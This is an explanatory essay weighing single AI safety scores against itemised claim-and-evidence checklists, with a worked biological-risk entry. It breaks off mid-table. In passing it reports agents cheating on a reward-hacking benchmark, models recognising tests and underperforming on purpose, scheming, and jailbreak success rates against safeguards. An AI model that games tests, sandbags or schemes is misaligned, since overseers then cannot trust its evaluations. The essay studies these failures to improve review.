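# Single AI safety scores and itemised checklists: which makes a model's risks easier to review

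## What a safety score and an itemised checklist are

Organisations that test AI models for safety publish their findings in two main forms. Some combine the results into one score or grade. Others report the results separately, or list specific claims about safety with the evidence on each. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that gives each model a single number, which the firm computes from five sets of tests. On the same day, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 separate sets of tests and a report on each of 78 model releases. The tracker's front page has no overall score.

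Gray Swan is among the companies that supported the risk taxonomy (a sorted list of possible harms) that Artificial Analysis launched with its index. But the two publishers present a model's risk in quite different forms, and people who work on AI safety disagree about which form is more useful to someone who has to judge that risk.

### The formats

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many models and score by the same rules. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to an exam. Gray Swan's Reward Hacking benchmark, for example, tests AI agents in 25 scenarios of ordinary work and records the share of runs in which the agent cheats. Benchmark results measure risk only indirectly. For biological danger, testers measure something easier to test, such as whether a model can give correct laboratory information, because, as CSET points out, nobody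 tests for that danger by carrying out an attack.

A composite score is one number or grade computed from several results. The formula is called the aggregation rule, and a component's weight is the share of the final score that it determines. Artificial Analysis averages a model's refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests it declines, with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives the refusal rate more weight. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would rank first.

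When a score is a weighted average, a good result on one component can make up for a poor result on another, which is called compensation. Suppose two thirds of a safety score depends on the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses, and one third on the percentage of harmless requests it answers. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones gets (2/3 × 90) + (1/3 × 60) = 80, the same score as a model with 80% on both.

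A letter grade is a composite score divided into bands. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses American school grades, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0. OpenAI's average of 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01 are both a C, while Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+. Other graders use words, such as "Poor" in the *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

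A profile lists separate results side by side without combining them. Gray Swan's entry for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra begins with three figures. An attacker's chance of breaking the safeguards in one attempt was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, and the model cheated in 0.8% of its runs on the Reward Hacking benchmark. The 0.8% is itself a mean over the benchmark's 25 scenarios, but a profile doesn't weigh chemical weapons risk against cheating at office work to combine them into a single score.

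Unlike a profile, which starts from tests, an itemised checklist starts from specific claims about safety. Each item sets out one claim, the evidence for and against it, and what is missing. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) contains material for several such items. One is the claim that o3, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, could not yet meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The evidence for it was OpenAI's judgement that its models were still only "on the cusp" of that ability. The evidence against it was that o3 matched or beat human experts on three biology tests. The missing part was any explanation of how OpenAI got from the test results to its conclusion, or of what result would have changed its mind. Stein-Perlman also set up a website for this kind of checking, announced in *New website analyzing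 AI companies' model evals*.

In everyday use, "checklist" often means something less detailed, a row of boxes to tick as each step is finished. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) included a table of this type, with a row for each model and a column for each of five safety benchmarks. A filled dot meant that the model had coverage on the benchmark, and an empty dot meant that it had none. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had three filled dots and two empty ones. The table showed which tests had been run on each model, but not how the model did on them.

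Lists that record only "done" or "not done" are good at exposing gaps in testing. According to a count that Kaiyom and colleagues cite, evaluations of the leading models had used just 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks that researchers published between 2018 and March 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that testing for responsible AI is increasing but still not keeping up with the technology. But a reviewer who wants to know how dangerous a model is needs the findings, which these lists leave out. The main alternative to the composite score is therefore a list that gives the evidence for and against each claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, divides the work behind such a list into three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the test measure, and what reason is there to think that the test supports the claim?

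A safety case goes further than a checklist and joins the claims into a single argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a report that uses evidence and an organised chain of reasoning to show that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. For example, the *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, guides a developer through arguing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. The format is much older than modern AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

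A safety case adds the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The international standard for systems and software assurance, quoted in training slides by NCC Group (2026), treats this reasoning as a separate element, an "assurance argument" that links evidence and assumptions to a claim. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers sometimes leave it out. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough.

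Feakins and colleagues also make the broader criticism that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy, whereas engineers in other industries maintain a case from early design to decommissioning. This seems fair for most of the work they survey, although the definition in the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* covers training as well as deployment. They also borrow the term "paper safety" for a case that has become a bureaucratic exercise and merely rubber-stamps a decision. Such a case is hardly better than a ticked checklist, even if it is much longer.

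### Models, products and companies

Whatever a safety rating's format, readers can easily mistake what it rates, and the names don't make this clear. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index rates models, while the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies.

A model is the trained system, and a deployed product is the model plus whatever its operator has put around it. *FORTRESS* (2025), which describes one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, separates the safeguards on frontier models into layers. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, often add filters that screen what goes into the model and what comes out, and monitor what users do. Only the trained refusals are part of the model. Somebody who downloads a model with open weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, free for anyone to copy) can run it on a private machine without the filters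 or the developer's monitoring.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. It does this because a motivated attacker would encounter each model that way, which is sensible if the question is what an attacker could get. As a result, one ranking can contain scores for a model with its surrounding safeguards and a model without them. A business that plans to put its own filters around an open-weight model will be running a product that nobody has scored. This matters to buyers because open-weight models fared worst in Gray Swan's results too, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

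Other assessments rate a company's practices. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including whistleblowing policy, internal governance and the company's stance on regulation. Prompting a model would not reveal these. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) assessed only the documents in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks, and scored them in percentages. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would reach 51%, almost three times the median. Stein-Perlman (2025) also scored companies, on the site AI Lab Watch, but told readers, "I endorse the words more than the numbers," and warned that the weights were largely judgement calls.

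Company ratings and model ratings overlap. Four of the Future of Life Institute's indicators, including HELM Safety, are model benchmarks or groups of them, so a model's test results count towards its developer's grade. But a company's grade can't be read as a grade for its models. Anthropic's C+, for example, applies to the company and not to any Claude model. A firm can protect whistleblowers well and still release a model that is easy to misuse, or release a model that refuses reliably without having published a plan for emergencies.

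### Who reviews, and what "easier" means

A reviewer is anyone who must judge a model's risk from a report, and different reviewers have different decisions to make. Some are buyers choosing between models, and Artificial Analysis wrote its index to help them pick the most appropriate model for a given use.

A developer's release committee must decide whether a single model is safe enough to ship, and ranking above a competitor's model does not settle that. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes companies' commitments to run evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards, and to have some oversight of the process. At OpenAI the committee is the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leadership can override the group's advice, a power the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove.

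Auditors care less about the verdict than about whether the evidence supports it. They depend heavily on what a developer shows them, because much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, as Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Regulators decide whether a model may be on the market and under what conditions, sometimes at short notice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release, citing national security.

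For any of these people, "easier to review" could mean three things, and two sides can't settle a disagreement about formats if they mean different ones.

An easier review could mean a faster one, which is the simplest sense to measure because reviews can be timed. A buyer considering GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon can compare two composite scores at a glance. In Gray Swan's tracker, the same buyer finds 16 results for one model and 8 for the other, and has to work out which results match before comparing them.

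It could lead to more accurate decisions, meaning that the reviewer's verdict matches the real risk more often. This is much harder to establish. Severe harms are rare, and benchmark results are only proxies for them, so there is seldom a right answer to check a verdict against. To measure accuracy, researchers have to find or build cases where the answer is known.

"Easier to review" could also mean easier to challenge. A sceptical reader could then find the exact step that looks wrong, examine the evidence for it and see whether the verdict changes without it. The Future of Life Institute allows some of this by publishing its grading sheets, so a company can dispute the facts under any indicator. But the overall grade is an average of grades from a panel of experts who each used their own weights, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The company therefore cannot find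 out which expert marked it down, or how much the disputed fact counted.

A format can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. For instance, an experiment that times readers provides little evidence about whether they chose the safer model.

There are three main positions on which format to use. Some people want reviewers to read mainly one score for each model, calculated with a published formula. Others want a list of claims with the evidence for and against each, which reviewers would weigh themselves. A third group would publish a headline score or grade and keep every item behind it open to inspection.

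## The case for a single score

Supporters of a single score make four claims. Reviewers have little time, and a score helps them decide where to look. Choosing between models means weighing one risk against another, and a published formula lets everyone see how that was done. Simple formulas also often predict better than experts do. Finally, a public ranking puts pressure on developers to improve. The claim about prediction has the most research behind it, but that research is about patients, students and borrowers, not AI models.

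### Knowing where to look

If Gray Swan ran every set of tests on every release in its tracker, there would be 1,326 results, and few buyers would read them all. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, publishes a dashboard with a Risk Index of six tests for high-risk behaviour, and ranks models by their average score. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* promises "apples-to-apples comparisons", because CAIS runs the same tests on every model. A table of the six separate results would also allow such comparisons, but the average makes them faster.

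On 26 May 2025, Stein-Perlman announced a new version of the AI Lab Watch scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. It gave each company a percentage in each of seven categories of action against extreme risks, and combined these into an overall percentage. Readers could click on any cell to see the information behind it. But he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

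Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers and said its layout seemed to emphasise the scores over the information. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing or any existing substitute. He said they conveyed a lot of real information that a more cautious design would lose, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value.

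One of the site's designers, who posts as habryka, defended the numbers on more practical grounds, arguing that without them readers would face a huge amount of prose. habryka said readers could use the numbers to see how the content was organised and to find the places where companies differed most, or where a score was unusually high or low. Another commenter, Matt Bamberger, liked being able to open each block, though it took him a moment to work out how.

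Anders Lindström liked the breakdown of each company's position on safety but wanted the percentages removed, arguing that it was silly to base a score on guesswork. When other readers disagreed, Lindström asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and nobody in the thread answered.

In July 2025, Stein-Perlman's scorecard gave OpenAI 37% for supporting safety research. That was its share of the weighted points for the actions he had listed in that category. He warned that the criteria were not exhaustive, so a company that did everything on the list and scored 100% might still be unsafe. Reviewers can therefore use the percentages to compare companies, but not to judge how much is enough.

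I think habryka's defence is right, but it mainly supports the category scores.

The widest gap in July's table was in safety research, where Anthropic had 68% and xAI had 0%. A reader can see this by looking along that row. An overall score can only show which company to read about first.

A single score also saves readers time only as long as someone else keeps reading the source material and updating the score. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, and readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether it is out of date.

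### Weighing in the open

Suppose one model resists biological misuse better and another cheats less at office work. A buyer who chooses between them has decided how much each risk matters, even if no one wrote that decision down. Supporters of a single score want it written down so that other people can check it.

Readers who distrust the weights in the AI Lab Watch scorecard can recalculate the overall scores with their own. The scorecard's weights ranged from 27% for assessing risks to 6% for planning, with 21% for preventing scheming (an AI system faking good behaviour while undermining safety measures). On these weights, Anthropic came first in July 2025 with a score of 27%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%. If all seven categories count equally, the scores become about 26%, 20% and 15%, and the order stays the same. But DeepMind beat Anthropic on planning, preventing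 scheming and preparing for extreme security, so a reader who cared only about those categories would put DeepMind first. Readers can't recalculate the Future of Life Institute's grades in this way.

A dispute over police bullets shows what weighing factors openly can achieve. The psychologist Robyn Dawes describes it in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they believed were better at stopping a person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets.

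When a city was choosing a bullet for its police, the researchers Hammond and Adelman separated the policy questions from the ballistics questions. Policymakers named three criteria: stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. Because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, the researchers weighted the criteria equally. This led them to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them than either the existing bullet or the one the police had asked for. The city council accepted it.

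Choosing between the new bullet and the old one required no trade-off, though, because the new one was better on every criterion. Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight of the bullets were outdone by some other bullet, and that any set of weights would have picked one of the eight. Much of the benefit came from rating each bullet on separate criteria, which an itemised checklist also does.

Dawes gives another example, this time with real trade-offs. In 1970 he suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a points system to divide fellowship cuts between departments. He was told, "you can't systemize human judgment." Six months later the committee adopted such a system, after realising that making the cuts by intuition was politically and ethically impossible. A regulator that restricts one model and allows another may be in a similar position.

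### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making a prediction from the same information. Grove and Meehl later called these the clinical method, in which people think the information over and perhaps discuss it, and the mechanical method, in which an equation or other fixed procedure produces the answer. Their paper, *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, covered 136 studies and found that the mechanical method was almost always as good or better.

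Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas had a modest average advantage over experts, of about 10% in accuracy. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. But experts were more accurate in no more than 5% of studies, according to a later summary that Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

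A "proper" linear model adds up the cues using the weights that best fit known outcomes. Nobody has such weights for AI safety, but Dawes reported that "improper" models also beat experts. These use weights chosen in some other way, such as by intuition, at random or by counting every cue equally.

One of his tasks was to predict how professors would rate graduate students at the University of Oregon, using their admission test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous colleges. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' later ratings, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Adding up the three cues with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure covers only 23 of the 111 students, so this comparison is shaky on its own, but other tasks gave similar results.

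In one task, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality test to predict whether patients would be diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. In two more, students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from ten cues. In the last, an artificial task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. For each task, Dawes and a colleague also built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each cue raised or lowered the prediction.

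| Task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the average judge on every task, and random weights did at least as well as the judge. Equal weights also beat fitted weights on three of the four tasks with results for both. Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes estimated that they need 15 to 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights.

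His explanation is that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. A formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded predicted how long the patients lived, but their overall severity ratings did not.

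### Whether the findings carry over to AI safety

In all these studies the researchers eventually knew the right answer, such as a diagnosis, a grade or how long a patient lived. AI safety scores mostly have no such outcome to check against. Researchers might be able to compare some scores with later reports of misuse, but no one can count the catastrophes that a model's safeguards prevented.

Universities would like to admit students who will have fulfilling careers, but they can't define a fulfilling career precisely and would have to wait decades to measure one. Dawes argued that they should still add up the cues they have, since they know roughly which cues matter and in which direction. The same reasoning supports a simple safety score. It is a reasonable bet, but it rests on an analogy with tasks where someone could check the answers.

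The analogy is weakest where good results on one component tend to come with bad results on another. Dawes's finding that exact weights hardly matter holds when the cues are unrelated or rise together. Take two cues on the same scale, X and Y, with a correlation of r. One formula counts Y double (X + 2Y) and another counts X double (2X + Y). The correlation between the two formulas' results is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

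If the cues are unrelated (r = 0), the formulas correlate at 0.80, so they rank things in broadly the same order. Their correlation falls to 0.50 at r = −0.5 and to zero at r = −0.8.

Safety results can conflict in this way. If a developer makes a model more cautious across the board, it will probably refuse more harmful requests, but it will also refuse more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis combines these two kinds of result. If they conflict strongly among the models it ranks, the choice of weights matters a great deal, and Dawes's results don't justify treating that choice as unimportant.

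A single score also suits some decisions better than others. Remus and Jenicke objected that correlations don't measure how serious different mistakes are, such as rejecting a good student or admitting a weak one. Dawes answered that most social choices involve picking the best of several options, for which people need a good ranking. His argument applies to a buyer comparing models, but not to a release committee, which could do far more harm by approving a dangerous model than by delaying a safe one.

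Finally, the formulas did better when both sides had the same information in a form that could be coded as numbers. An itemised checklist can include things that no score takes in, such as a missing test or evidence that only weakly supports a claim. The research therefore supports a narrower conclusion than some advocates of scores would like. A buyer who has only a row of test results, and has to rank models by them, should probably use a formula fixed in advance instead of judging how much weight to give each result.

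### Pressure on developers

A rating can also help people who never choose a model, if it makes developers behave better. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scores AI developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose, with one point for each of 100 items. Bommasani and colleagues expect the index to give developers concrete targets, to help employees who want more openness, and to make it easier for journalists, investors, customers and policymakers to put pressure on developers.

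This index also provides the best evidence that a rating has changed what AI developers do. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, and all eight developers in both editions improved. Part of the rise came from a change of method, because the researchers searched for public information in the first edition and asked companies for reports in the second. But the reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 items per developer. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies also set up internal processes to produce the reports.

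It is hard to credit the single score with these gains, because companies were answering 100 specific questions, and a list of the answers without a total might have had much the same effect. The average also fell back to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had revised the questions and changed the set of companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

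Five of the largest developers, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a ranking mostly puts pressure on developers near the bottom.

Evidence from outside this index is more encouraging about the effects of publicity. Bommasani and colleagues describe an audit that found large gaps in how well three companies' face recognition systems worked for different demographic groups. A year later, those three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while two systems that the first audit had not covered had gaps about as large as the original ones. Those two systems serve as a rough comparison group, so this is stronger evidence than a rise in scores alone. However, the audit had exposed a specific failing rather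 than a low overall grade.

So far there is little more than assertion that a single score changes safety practice at AI developers. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the industry was taking the institute's index more seriously. He pointed out that four of the five American companies now answered its survey, and cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. Neither point shows that a grade caused a company to change how it builds or releases models. Of the eight companies that the institute had also graded the previous winter, four had lower grades by July 2026 and only Meta had a higher one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. They might have weakened them further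 without the index, but nobody has shown that.

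## The case for listing claims with their evidence

People who prefer an itemised checklist mostly want to check a developer's reasoning. Samadi's (2026) central test in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* is whether a reader can reconstruct how the evidence led to the decision, whereas a composite score gives the reader only the result.

A tester can check a claim such as "this model refuses dangerous biology requests even with its filters off" by turning off the filters and sending the model such requests. A reviewer who doubts a safety score of 80 can check the arithmetic and argue about the weights, but no experiment would show that 80 is wrong.

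SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its filters off and with every safeguard on before OpenAI released it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its filters off refused only 2.1% of requests in one dangerous task, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100%. With every safeguard on, the model had refused all the requests throughout, so a score for the finished product wouldn't have shown the failure. The failure still mattered, because attackers sometimes get past filters and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted users.

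A list also shows reviewers what nobody tested. Suppose a model scores 90 on each of two tests and would score 30 on a third. Its average is 70 with the third test and 90 without it, so the developer gains by leaving that test out unless the aggregation rule penalises gaps. On a list, the third entry would be blank. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to reading test results, tells readers that a blank means "not reported" and that a missing safety test is itself a finding.

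A correction to a list also affects only the claims it concerns, so readers know which of their conclusions to revisit. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed a single figure in its system card for GPT-6 Astra (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that the model's result on one biology test fell from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original run had used web search, while the runs for the models it was compared with had not. OpenAI keeps a log of such changes, and in September it had also corrected the card's health results after finding a misconfigured test. A reader who relied on the card for its cybersecurity findings could ignore both corrections. The list doesn't save the publisher any work, since it can recalculate a composite score just as quickly.

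### How an entry is built

A full entry has eight parts: the claim, its scope, the threshold, the evidence for it, the evidence against it, who did the testing, what is missing and the current status. Scope and threshold need the most care, because a small change in either can turn a true claim into a false one.

A claim's scope covers the model version and whether its safeguards were on. OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 is the same trained system as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI changed what it will answer and limited its use to approved organisations. Infobae reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on one test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. A reviewer therefore needs a separate entry for each model.

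The threshold is the result at which the claim fails. For the same test, OpenAI uses 80% as an indicative threshold for "High" capability, its second most serious level. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, which is just under. But a model that declines a question may well know the answer, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct. That came to 85.0%. Whether the model crossed the line therefore depends on how OpenAI counts refusals, and a useful entry records the counting rule next to the number. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, propose a general framework for this kind of judgement. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "uplift" means the extra help a model gives.)

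For each claim, the checklist gives the evidence against it a separate line, so nobody can hide that evidence in a caveat. Another line shows who ran the tests, so readers can discount results from people with a stake in the outcome. The "what is missing" line lists tests nobody ran and explanations nobody gave.

The status listed for each claim records a judgement made on a particular date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. SecureBio now repeats its refusal test regularly. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57%. An undated entry on how often that model refuses harmless prompts would have become outdated without anyone noticing.

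### Safety cases and defeaters

Listing claims with their evidence comes from safety cases, which split a broad claim, such as "this system is safe enough to release", into narrower claims until each one is supported by evidence. An itemised checklist usually omits the tree of arguments connecting these claims, so it is quicker to read, but the reviewer has to judge whether the claims together show that the system is safe enough.

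Safety engineers also record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might fail. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a method based on defeaters called eliminative argumentation. A defeater can be a reason to think that the claim is false, that the evidence is faulty, or that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim.

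Reviewers might have different reasons to doubt a claim that a model refuses dangerous requests. A successful jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past the safeguards) is a reason to think the claim is false. A misconfigured test makes the evidence faulty. If the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than it would with a real user, the evidence could be accurate and still not support the claim.

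In eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as engineers rule out defeaters (reasons to doubt it), and more supporting evidence of the same kind adds little. Ten further refusal tests would not help much if the model could recognise all ten as tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its own flagship model, has a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance just before the conclusion of the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

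### A worked entry on biological weapons

In 2025, OpenAI claimed that o3 couldn't meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It no longer claims this about its best models. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI defined that threshold in 2025 as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

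The claim can therefore only cover the product with its safeguards on. OpenAI doesn't use the wording below, but its decision to release the model publicly depends on a similar claim.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-6.2 Astra, as the public can use it, gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons |
| Scope | The version that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, with all safeguards on. Trusted users with filters off need a separate entry |
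| Threshold | Meaningful help to a novice in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI judges that the underlying model meets this |
| Evidence for | With all safeguards on, the model refused every request in an outside test of one dangerous task. After a fix, it also did so with its filters off |
| Evidence against | The model far outscores human experts on virology questions. Attackers broke its biological safeguards in 2.9% of single attempts. OpenAI saw its resistance to jailbreaks get worse during development |
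| Who tested | OpenAI, SecureBio (with early access from OpenAI) and Gray Swan |
| What is missing | Outside tests with novices as the users, and an agreed limit on how many successful attacks are too many |
| Status, 2 December 2026 | Supported on the refusal test, open for persistent attackers |

The strength of the evidence varies a good deal from item to item. SecureBio found that the model scored about 61% on the virology test, compared with 21.6% for human experts. But it ran the test with the filters off and left out questions the model refused, so the result is strong evidence about what the model knows but weak evidence about what the public can get from it.

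Gray Swan's 2.9% is more worrying than it looks, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 24 attempts would be 1 − 0.971²⁴, or about 51%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and a company can ban an account that keeps trying. Even so, a reviewer should ask about repeated attacks before accepting the claim.

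A successful jailbreak also doesn't give someone a weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra says that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path with many other barriers. She adds that the risk of the whole path is very hard to test, so evaluators rely on "snapshots" of parts of it.

At least one laboratory study, run by the organisation Active Site in 2025, has tested novices directly. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the transcripts to work out why AI models had not helped the participants. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If wrong advice was part of the reason, the study supports the claim less than it first appears to, because the finding may not hold for a later model that makes fewer mistakes, and GPT-6.2 Astra is more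 than a year newer.

OpenAI's card contains other biology results that belong outside this entry. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three exploratory tests from the card. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it invents methods in computational biology, and in the third, it runs a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. These tests mostly concern what a model could do for a trained scientist, so adding them would lengthen the entry without giving a reviewer much information about novices.

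A release committee reading the entry would know to ask next for a test with determined attackers who can make many attempts. It would also know that the claim provides no assurance about a leaked copy of the model, because all the supporting evidence depends on training or filters that someone with a copy could try to remove.

### Checking the companies' own reports

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman read the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in this way. His main complaint, as with o3, was that the companies didn't explain how they got from their test results to their conclusions. Google DeepMind, for instance, gave results from six multiple-choice tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without comparing them to human performance. On one set of three cyber tests, Anthropic wrote only that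 Claude Opus 4 had done "generally" better than an older model, which had passed two of them.

He also argued that the companies were not getting the best performance out of their own models, a step known as elicitation. A tester who withholds a useful tool, or allows only one attempt, will underestimate what a real user could achieve. He gave three cases where a different method moved the score sharply:

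- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind recalculated its only test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, and the score went from about 0.15 to about 0.72.
- Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of a research benchmark where METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable.

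Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because the companies published too little for a systematic check. He also accepted that Meta's model was not dangerous. The retest invalidated Meta's reasoning but not its conclusion. An itemised entry can easily record this, because a reviewer can strike out one piece of evidence and see what remains. In a composite score, the 5% would just be a wrong number, with no record that the conclusion still held.

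One commenter asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Stein-Perlman himself doubted that test results would affect the companies' decisions much in practice. If he is right, better reports would mainly help people outside the companies.

The biggest change on biological risk since then is in what developers claim. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice. By June 2026, Anthropic was treating Mythos 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel ones, but admitted that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Both companies have therefore stopped denying the ability where Stein-Perlman found their denials weakest, and now rely on safeguards. This is more honest,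 but reviewers now need good evidence about those safeguards.

Some of the reporting has also improved. OpenAI's 80% threshold is the kind of figure Stein-Perlman had asked for, and SecureBio published its own account of GPT-6.2 Astra, including the fault it found. The relevant part of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon presents a threat model (an account of who might cause harm and how), then capability assessments, independent testing and a conclusion.

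The explanations have improved less than the structure. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi found the same report frustrating because it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. thezvi also noticed that Google changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead.

### Templates for auditing claims

Several groups have tried to turn this kind of reading into a standard procedure. Samadi's June 2026 template rates how well a public document supports a claim, not whether the model is safe. A reader picks a claim, rates the document from 0 to 4 in eight categories, then divides each rating by four and multiplies it by that category's weight. Samadi demonstrates the method on a passage in which OpenAI promises to publish test results for major releases.

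| Category | Weight | Rating out of 4 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Threat model | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Capability evidence | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Threshold and decision rule | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Safeguards and remaining risk | 18 | 2 | 9 |
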